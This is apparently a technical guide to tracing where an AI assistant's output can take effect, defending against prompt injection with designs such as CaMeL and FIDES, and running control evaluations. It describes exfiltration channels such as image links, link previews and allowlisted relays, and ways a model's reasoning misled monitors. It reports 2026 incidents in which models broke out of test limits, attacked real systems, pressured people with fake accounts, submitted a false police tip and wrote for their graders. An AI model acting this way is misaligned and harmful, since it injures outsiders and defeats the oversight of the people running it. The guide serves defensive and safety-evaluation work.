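A search for missing pathways should look for any outside effect, however minor, and leave ranking by severity until later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases, including one type in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. An inventory still needs cases like these, because even a harmless form submission shows that the model's text can reach the website.

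METR (2026) was more cautious in reporting on its own evaluations, describing its scan as "initial" and writing that it currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A team could apply similar caution to its inventory by recording which logs it searched, how it chose them and which it left out. The search should start with recorded tool calls and their results, since Anthropic found that a model's stated reasoning can mislead an automated monitor that reads it.

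A log search can find only what the system recorded. The Anthropic agent that deleted other people's computing jobs had no monitoring record, so no search of the monitoring logs would have found it.

### What each check can find

The checks overlap less than one might expect:

| Pathway | Static analysis | Network observation | Log search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell command that the software rarely runs | Yes, if the team has the code | Only if a test triggers it and it contacts a server | Only if it has already run and left a record |
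| An image that a customer's browser loads | Only if the analysis covers the chat page's code | Yes, at the receiving server | The address, but not the request |
| A link preview made by another company's server | No | Yes, at the receiving server | The link, but not the request |
| An internet connection that nobody knew about | No | Yes | Yes, if the model used it |
| A saved file that a nightly job acts on | Only if the analysis connects both programs | Only if the job contacts a server | The saving of the file, and the job if it keeps a log |
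| A person who follows bad advice | No | No | The advice, but usually not what the person did |

If a team has time for only one check, network observation with a test server is probably the best choice for an assistant that handles private data. It takes fairly little effort and can find the image and preview leaks that have affected many products. Static analysis may be more useful for an assistant that mostly writes and runs code inside the company. None of the checks is good at finding effects that happen when people act on the assistant's text, so the engineers also need to ask staff what they do with its suggestions and compare records such as refunds with the advice that preceded them.

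A calculation in Xu and colleagues' paper could help a team decide when it has tested enough. They estimated the probability that the next program would need a label they didn't have. They used the *Good–Turing estimator*, which divides the number of labels that appeared in exactly one file by the total number of files. Only one label appeared in exactly one of their 1,140 files, so the estimate was 1/1,140, or 0.09%.

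A team could do the same with consumers. Suppose the furniture shop's engineers run 200 varied test conversations and record which consumers act in each. If three consumers each appear in only one conversation, the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new consumer is roughly 3/200, or 1.5%. This estimate holds only if the next conversation resembles the ones tested. If the engineers test only the website, it doesn't apply to the phone app.

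### When to reopen the inventory

Even an inventory that passes every check describes the system only as it was on that day. These events should prompt the team to review it:

- *A new client.* A phone app, browser extension or email version may display the same replies with a different renderer.
- *A new plug-in or connector.* It may add a place where strangers' text enters the system as well as new actions. The team should also recheck older tools, because a harmless one may become risky in combination with the new one.
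- *A new model.* The software may be the same, but the new model might write links, code or escape codes that the old one rarely did. The team should retest any entry marked harmless only because the previous model refused to cooperate.
- *A changed vendor setting.* TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the program's auto mode, which runs tools without stopping to ask the user, became the default in mid-August 2026. If a company's inventory recorded in July that a person approved each command, the entry could have been wrong by September even if nobody at the company had changed anything.
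- *A preview feature.* Vendors often offer new features to some customers before they have finished the documentation. An inventory based on the documentation would miss them.
- *A new permission or exception.* A site added to an allowlist for one project may remain available to every other project that uses the same list.
- *An incident at another company.* OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own logs. A published flaw in a similar product is a good reason to test for the same flaw.

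After each change, the team can start with the entries it affects and then trace forward from anything new, without repeating the whole inventory. Changes by vendors are the hardest to notice because they may leave no record inside the company. The best way to catch them is probably to send the harmless test replies through every surface regularly, perhaps weekly, and compare the requests that arrive with those from the previous test.

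Checking on a schedule may not be enough where a mistake could do serious harm. When outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, even if nobody has knowingly changed it. Some of the environments behind the four incidents had been connected to the internet since at least January, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed until July.

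## Using the inventory to defend against prompt injection

Once the inventory matches the running system, a team can decide which pathways to close. Closing a pathway helps defend against prompt injection because software can block a harmful effect even if nobody recognises the injected text.

In March 2026 OpenAI explained how it applies source-sink analysis to ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a source of influence over the model and a dangerous sink, so removing either one stops the attack. Sources are hard to remove, since an email assistant, for example, has to read strangers' emails. They are also hard to screen, because the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use on each other. OpenAI compares recognising such text to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says that filters between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch well-developed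 attacks. The inventory lists the sinks, many of which the company can change.

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten the employee, and sometimes this will work. Employers therefore use other systems to cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. The cap limits the loss even when a lie or threat works.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to trace the path from untrusted text to a serious effect, then find a boundary, independent of the agent, that limits the effect. In one example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply is sent limits that one action, but the agent has already read the cases and could disclose them through another permitted path. The inventory should list any other such paths.

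### Which combinations to forbid

The best-known rule, from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is to avoid giving an agent all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily get an agent with all three to steal data, and removing any one prevents the theft. Willison considers external communication generally the easiest to remove. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* points out that the task often determines which part can be removed. An agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read untrusted content, so its owner must remove its access to either private data or the network.

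Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is similar but broader. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs a person to approve its actions or another reliable way to validate them.

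Meta's example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. It breaks both rules, because a spam email could tell it to forward private messages to the attacker. Suppose its developers stop it from sending email but still let it delete messages. It would then satisfy Willison's rule, because the attacker could no longer receive anything. It would still break Meta's, because deleting a message changes state, and a spam email could make the bot empty the inbox. Meta's rule therefore better suits an inventory that covers changed records as well as leaks. It is also harder to follow, because many useful assistants read strangers' text and change something.

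Both rules require developers to know whether an agent can communicate externally, and they may get this wrong if they check only its tool list. In May 2026 Willison described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Its messages could contain outside images, which sent data to an outsider when the user opened the message. Allowing new emails only to trusted recipients, one of Meta's suggested fixes for Email-Bot, would not have prevented this leak, because the message went to the agent's own user. Removing outside images from anything the agent writes would close this pathway, but developers first have to know that the images load.

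### CaMeL

Forbidding whole combinations of properties rules out a lot of useful work. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, let an agent have all three properties but track where each piece of data came from and block particular uses of it.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" proposal, in which a *privileged* model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in the dual LLM design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan but can replace Bob's address, so the assistant follows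 its plan and sends the document to someone else.

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable, whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model extracts Bob's address and the document's name from the notes.
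4. The interpreter tags each value with its *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it is as untrusted as they are.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy for email might allow known addresses and ask the user about any other.

This guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan. The policies, if suitably written, then limit what the text can do within the plan. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the extracted values are true, so an attacker could still get the assistant to send Bob the wrong document if the policies allow him to read it.

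The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing what the tools return. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. These results may exaggerate the drawback, since the researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test software.

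CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a different set of 112 tasks, in which several agents worked together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests ran CaMeL without security policies, so these figures exclude any further drop the policies would cause.

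### FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines data x and y to produce z, the new label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If either input is untrusted, so is the result. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

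The conversation has a label too. In an ordinary agent, reading one stranger's email would make everything after it untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting any data with a stricter label than the conversation's into a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model then has three choices:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without reading it.
- It can have an isolated model answer a question about the contents, in a fixed format such as yes or no.
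- It can read the contents, which makes the conversation untrusted and restricts later tool calls.

Before a tool runs, software checks the labels against two basic policies. A call with serious consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it. A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. Developers decide which policies apply to each tool.

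Suppose a user asks the agent to look for a meeting request in the three newest emails and add any meeting to the calendar. The isolated model answers yes or no, so the planning model receives only one bit of information about the emails. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into another variable, and the agent passes that variable to the calendar tool. This requires a policy that allows a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text. An attacker could invent a meeting, but one bit isn't enough to give the planning model new instructions.

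Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, meaning secret data can't flow directly to where an outsider can see it. An outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order, as with Claude's choice of links in Paul's attack.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. This table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

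| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. Many of the remaining task failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

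### What later work added

In May 2026, Microsoft announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework (Microsoft, 2026). Research on both designs has found situations that the original versions don't handle.

Prompt injection can succeed in a system of several agents even when CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system, with one agent to read a database, one to send notifications and one to coordinate them. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its instructions to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user, including a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The researchers then developed multi-CaMeL, which adds a separate slot for data in messages between agents and whose interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. It stopped every attack in their tests. An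 inventory entry for a message to another agent should therefore record whether the text arrives as instructions or as data.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But if the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an attacker can make an advertisement look like one, so that the agent clicks it and visits the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Policies help little here because a click has no fixed meaning that software could check.

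CaMeL can also detect a problem late. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the agent's plan omits the approval. CaMeL would refuse only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs and shows the planning model how the plan could break the rule, so that the model can repair it. It may reject some safe plans, because it only approximates how loops behave.

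*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. *A2M* (2026) tested checks modelled on FIDES, rather than FIDES itself, with one model, GLM-4.6, and between 11% and 23% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the attacker's goal. This suggests that a team's own version may not provide the protection described in the original paper.

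For an inventory, the most important limit is that both designs protect only the sinks they are set up to check. Both check tool calls, but FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless by default, although Costa and colleagues say developers can check replies too. If the furniture shop used FIDES with this default, the agent could put a customer's address into an image link in its reply. No tool call would occur, so no policy would apply, and the customer's browser would send the address out. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a related design, which "by construction" doesn't protect any channel outside the software's control. The team has to find such channels before it can add a check or remove the effect.

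### Guards for the furniture shop

The furniture shop's assistant has all three parts of the trifecta. It reads customers' tickets, it reads web pages and messages that other people wrote, and it can send data out through six pathways without a person acting. Four guards cover all six pathways, and none of the guards requires CaMeL or FIDES.

| Pathway | Guard | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
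| Web chat view, phone app and email notification | The shop's server removes outside images and web addresses from every reply | Pictures and links from other companies' sites |
| Link preview in team chat | The alert software turns previews off | Page titles and thumbnails in staff alerts |
| Page-fetch tool | Software builds the courier's tracking address from the order record | Every other web page |
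| Script runner | It has no network access | Live data and downloaded code libraries |

*The display rule* belongs on the server, before the reply goes to the website, the app or the mail system, because the shop doesn't control customers' mail programs. Many of those programs turn plain-text web addresses into links, so the rule removes those addresses too. If the chat window shows replies as they arrive, the server has to clean each piece before passing it on.

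The assistant can still show photos of the shop's furniture. It gives a product number, and the server inserts the matching photo from the shop's website. The server can add a courier's tracking link in the same way. Customers lose fairly little, mainly links such as one to a manufacturer's assembly video.

The preview setting needs separate attention because the staff alert may quote the original reply instead of the cleaned one. Turning previews off only for these alerts leaves them on for messages that staff write. The pathway still needs an owner to maintain the setting.

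*The page-fetch tool* exists to check on deliveries. Restricting it to couriers' websites would limit where its requests go but not what they contain, a gap that *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes in a destination rule. It's safer for the assistant to supply only an order number. Software then confirms that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation, looks up the tracking number and writes the web address. The software should also refuse redirects to other sites, which Lan and colleagues recommend checking for.

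The tool should also limit the number of requests per conversation. *The Framing Gap* (2026) notes that checking each request separately does not limit what many requests can reveal together. Here the assistant could still choose when to check an order, but only the courier would see the requests.

This guard reduces the assistant's usefulness the most, because the assistant can no longer look up a manufacturer's care instructions. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) argues that lists of permitted sites are impractical for agents that need to retrieve information from many places. That objection is fair for a research assistant, but the shop uses only a few couriers. For a research assistant, Meta suggests limiting access to private data instead by running the browser in a sandbox with no saved logins.

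The script runner is the easiest to restrict. It calculates dates and prices, and the shop can supply the current prices in a file, so the script doesn't need network access. The network block has to cover DNS lookups too.

These guards don't stop every attack, because a customer can be an attacker too. If the assistant can read every ticket, a customer might persuade it to reveal another customer's address in an ordinary reply. Removing images wouldn't prevent this, so the shop should give the assistant a database account that can read only the current customer's tickets.

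The assistant can still change tickets and save notes, so it has all three properties under Meta's rule. The shop could let it add notes but not edit existing ones, and mark each note as the assistant's so that the payments staff don't mistake it for an approval. A fixed limit on refunds would reduce the loss if a human agent accepted a bad suggestion.

### Do people get tired of confirming?

The shop's four guards work without confirmation prompts. This avoids a common objection to limits of this kind, which is that they produce prompts that people soon approve without reading. Some tasks do need approval, but tracking where data came from can reduce the number of prompts.

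*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how many approvals different agents needed on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, because it asked only when an action failed a policy check. The paper's new agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

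Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy, and the agent can then do all ten. This saves nine prompts but makes the one answer much more important. Kolluri and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people would reject malicious actions. Fewer prompts should help people pay attention, but the experiment can't show how much.

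UT Austin's slides recommend deciding in advance which approval prompts must never become routine. Edits to files that users can restore can proceed without an approval prompt. Any action that reaches outside the computer or can't be undone should require one or be blocked outright.

### Can allowlisted sites pass data on?

They can, and the relays in EchoLeak and SearchLeak were not isolated cases. Willison describes three more:

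- Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could contact only a short list of sites. One was Anthropic's own service for developers, where files could go to an attacker's account instead of the user's.
- The default list in Google's Antigravity included a public site that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there.
- Salesforce's Agentforce allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received the data. Salesforce corrected its list and added a check on the links that its agents produce.

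An inventory entry should therefore name the account or exact address as well as the site, and the team should check that the company still controls each of its own domains on the list. If the team can't establish who receives the data, it should assume an outsider does.

This is a good reason to keep the lists short, but they are still useful because finding a relay is harder for an attacker than using any server. The shop's page-fetch tool also doesn't rely on the list alone, because the model can't write any part of the address.

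### Will better models make the limits unnecessary?

Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions. In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues published results for five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks per model and no CaMeL:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
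| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |

A low rate doesn't always mean a model recognises attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed at most ordinary tasks, so it may have been bad at carrying out the attacker's instructions too. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, which may have lowered both of its figures.

GPT-5.5's result is impressive, but it comes from a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might succeed, and cite a large test in which such attacks sometimes worked against every leading model. Kolluri and colleagues cite another study in which attacks got past a combination of two training-based defences every time.

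Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Fable 5's rate of 1.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 46 attempts. Zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, which would give an even chance after 173 attempts. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't, since a model that resists an email once will probably resist the same email again, but an attacker can easily send a few hundred different emails.

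OpenAI says its training already makes ChatGPT refuse to comply in most of the attacks it knows of, but OpenAI still checks links for the cases where training fails. It expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. For example, a furniture shop might well choose a cheaper model to answer customers' questions.

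The limits also seem to hinder better models less, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had smaller losses under CaMeL. An improved model is therefore a reason to revisit guards that remove something valuable, such as the shop's ban on fetching other web pages, but not much of a reason to give the script runner a network connection it doesn't need.

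## Using the inventory to test models that may be working against their overseers

The furniture shop's guards are mainly meant to stop outsiders from misusing the assistant. In a control evaluation, the adversary is the assistant itself, so harmful text could appear even in a reply to an ordinary question about a late sofa.

Some of the guards work equally well against both adversaries. The shop's server removes outside images regardless of why the model wrote them, and the script runner has no network connection to misuse. Guards that depend on where text came from lose much of their value against a subversive model. FIDES refuses a serious action if untrusted data influenced it, but a subversive model could take a harmful action after reading only trusted data. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan, so the plan may be harmful if that model is the adversary. Both designs' rules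 about who may receive which data would still apply.

### All twelve consumers matter

Six of the shop's twelve consumers can send data outside without a person acting. A subversive model could also do damage inside the shop, so testers need to include the other six:

| Consumer | Possible harm | What testers need to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Copy button | A customer pastes bad instructions elsewhere | The copied text and the displayed text |
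| Ticket-database query | A record becomes wrong | The database before and after |
| Tool-call parser | It starts a tool that nobody wanted | The calls it passed on and the customer's request |
| Saved notes | A later conversation relies on a false statement | Later replies with and without the note |
| Log viewer | Staff misunderstand what went wrong | The log and a record the model can't write to |
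| Human agent | The shop pays a refund it doesn't owe | The refund and the order |

A test that ends when the model finishes its reply would miss most of these effects. A false note might have no effect until another customer asks about the same product. An engineer may open the log viewer only after something has gone wrong. If the log includes the assistant's own summary of its work, the engineer may accept that summary as the explanation.

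Testing also adds consumers that customers never see. A *grader* is a program or person that scores a model's output, and a *monitor* is one that checks it for signs of trouble. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even when the task hadn't mentioned one. The model also kept adding disclaimers to score well on a measure meant to reward honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training tasks. This shows that a model can learn to write for its grader, though it isn't evidence of subversion. The inventory therefore needs an entry for the grader.

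A monitor can read the model's reasoning, which many current models write out before they act. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its own security incidents, they caught all but the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. The reasoning should therefore have its own entry in the inventory, even if no customer can see it and no program runs it.

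### What a test result covers

A control evaluation can support claims only about the pathways connected during the test. Suppose the shop's testers connect the web chat view, the ticket query and the saved notes, and the safeguards stop every harmful attempt. The result is evidence about those three consumers only, and the testers should name the other nine when they report it.

Missing pathways matter more here than in most kinds of testing because a capable adversary would look for the weakest one. If the guards on pathway *i* stop an attempt with probability gᵢ, an adversary that knows all of these probabilities succeeds on a single attempt with probability

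1 − min(g₁, …, gₙ)

Suppose the guards stop 99% of attempts on eleven of the shop's pathways and 50% on the twelfth. A test that leaves out the twelfth would put the adversary's chance of success at 1%, when it is really 50%. A real model wouldn't know the probabilities exactly, so the formula describes the worst case. Averaging the results across pathways would still be misleading, because the adversary doesn't have to use them equally.

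The test also has to use consumers that behave like the real ones. If the testers replace the chat view with a program that stores replies as plain text, no image will load, and they may wrongly conclude that the safeguards prevented a leak. When testers report a control evaluation, they should state which consumers were real, which were imitations and which they left out, and how long they watched for delayed effects.

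### Harm pathways

Anthropic's risk reports use "pathway" differently. In these reports, a *harm pathway* is a way a model's misbehaviour could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) uses "sabotage risk" for autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. It excludes cases where people's deliberate harmful acts are central.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report names eight harm pathways. Here are five, with examples of the consumers that each would require:

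| Harm pathway | Consumers that it would require |
|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | Researchers who rely on the results |
| Hidden flaws in code | Reviewers and the build server |
| Corrupted training data for later models | Programs or people that select and label the data |
| A model running outside its developer's control | A network connection and a computer that would run it |
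| Bad decisions in a government | Officials who read the model's advice |

A harm pathway is usually a chain of pathways like those in the inventory. Blocking one consumer breaks the chain only if nothing else can have the same effect. For example, preventing a model from editing a training dataset doesn't protect the data if a program also collects the model's replies for training. The team would find that program in the inventory.

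The list of harms also helps show which entries deserve attention. A seemingly harmless entry, such as a label that a model attaches to a transcript, matters if other people use the labels to decide which transcripts to read or train on. Research on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog includes case studies of an agent altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who acts on its behalf. The stated purpose was to give developers concrete behaviour to measure. An agent could do any of the four without sending data outside the organisation.

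An estimate of the risk therefore depends on the inventory being right. If a company argues that monitoring would reveal sabotage, somebody has to check that the monitoring covers every place where the model's text goes. It didn't cover the sub-agent that deleted other people's computing jobs at Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. (*Misalignment* means that a model doesn't reliably act as its developers intend.)

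METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought Anthropic's tests might have missed milder misbehaviour, partly because the model could sometimes detect that it was being tested. METR also gave some weight to the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about effects people would notice, but weaker evidence about effects nobody was looking for. Anthropic didn't discover until August that an early version of the model had broken into real systems during a test in January.

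### What happened in the 2026 test environments

The best public evidence about how test environments fail comes from a series of incidents in 2026. Some involved cybersecurity tests that measured how well models could break into computer systems. These were capability tests, not control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold against a subversive model. But control evaluations use similar environments, which can fail in the same way.

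OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July through a previously unknown software flaw. In Anthropic's four incidents, a mistake had left the internet connection open, so the models didn't have to escape. None of the prompts identified which systems were part of the exercise. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs.

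Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the January incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task because it had become impossible. The abort command didn't work because of a mistake in the harness, and the model went on to break into other organisations' systems. An inventory normally lists what text can do, so it would leave out a command that does nothing. An inventory for a test environment should still include the abort command, and someone should try it before the test begins.

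The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had connected its test environment to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that testers wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, so they also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. They ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of those runs as Mythos 5's, which gives this breakdown:

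| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside the limits in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These figures are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. Some prompts were misconfigured, so the agent believed it had to go beyond the challenge to solve it. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

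Those messages are a pathway that a list of each agent's tools would probably miss. AISI had separated the agents from its other systems, but the agents could all read and write on the same public website. Testers who run many copies of a model should check whether text from one run can reach another, and clear any shared storage between runs.

People were consumers in this incident too. The agent that proposed the malicious code change used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer, and sent messages and files to other people. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that the outcome had sometimes depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

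The milder cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October came from internal use as well as evaluations. Some involved US federal, state and local government websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a murder. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

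The spam filter worked as a guard, but nobody at Anthropic had put it there and the testers did not control it. A test environment's inventory should not count such outside protections as existing guards unless the testers have checked them. The case also shows that "can browse the web" is too vague an entry. Reading pages and submitting forms need separate entries, because a model that can submit a form can create work for whoever reads it. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

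### Anthropic's August practices

On 31 August Anthropic published a set of practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and said that it now follows the same practices itself. The practices don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

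Not all of the practices would work equally well against a subversive model:

| Practice | What testers do | Does it rely on the model cooperating? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation by default | Allow no connection except the one to the model, and keep its access keys outside the environment | No |
| Verification | Check the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model look for weaknesses under close supervision | The check doesn't; the search does |
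| A solvable task | Confirm that the challenge has a solution within its limits | No |
| Stated scope | Put the permitted targets, actions and network limits in every prompt | Yes |
| Live monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it goes outside the scope | Partly, because the model writes the reasoning |

During the search for weaknesses, testers instruct the model to stop and report if it escapes the sandbox. Anthropic recommends running the search without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model reports a weakness, the testers can fix it. If it reports nothing, testers running a control evaluation can't treat that as proof that the environment is secure, since a subversive model might not report what it finds. Another model or a human specialist should do the same search.

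Anthropic recommends wording the scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of stating that the model has no access. A statement can turn out to be false, as it did in all four incidents, which gives the model a reason to doubt the rest of the prompt. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network.

Stating a test's scope in the prompt wouldn't restrain a subversive model, but it makes the result easier to interpret. If the prompt forbids an action and the model does it anyway, the testers don't have to argue about whether it misunderstood the task. In the AISI incident, nobody had told the agents not to use their internet access to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

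Testers should also check that the task has a solution. According to Anthropic, agents that can't complete a task often look for another way, which makes them more likely to go outside the limits. Testers might use an impossible task to see what a model does under pressure, but they should choose it deliberately and tighten the isolation first.

The monitor also needs the scope, because otherwise it can't distinguish an attack on the intended target from an attack on a stranger. Anthropic's real-time classifier blocks a suspicious action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

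Anthropic reported in September that its new live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. This is useful evidence that such incidents are less likely to recur, but weaker evidence about different behaviour, because Anthropic already knew what these monitors had to find.

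AISI reached much the same conclusions. It discovered its incident when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped the runs within an hour. It had not been monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, which allowed most evaluations to resume.

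### Realism and containment

Isolating a model makes the test less like real use. A hacking test without internet access may underestimate a model that would normally download tools or look up documentation. Anthropic wrote in July that evaluators needed a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

Testers can avoid real effects by simulating everything. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the computer systems and the people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through software that they trust and install. Because no real person or system was at risk, the testers could study behaviour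 that would have been reckless to allow on the real internet.

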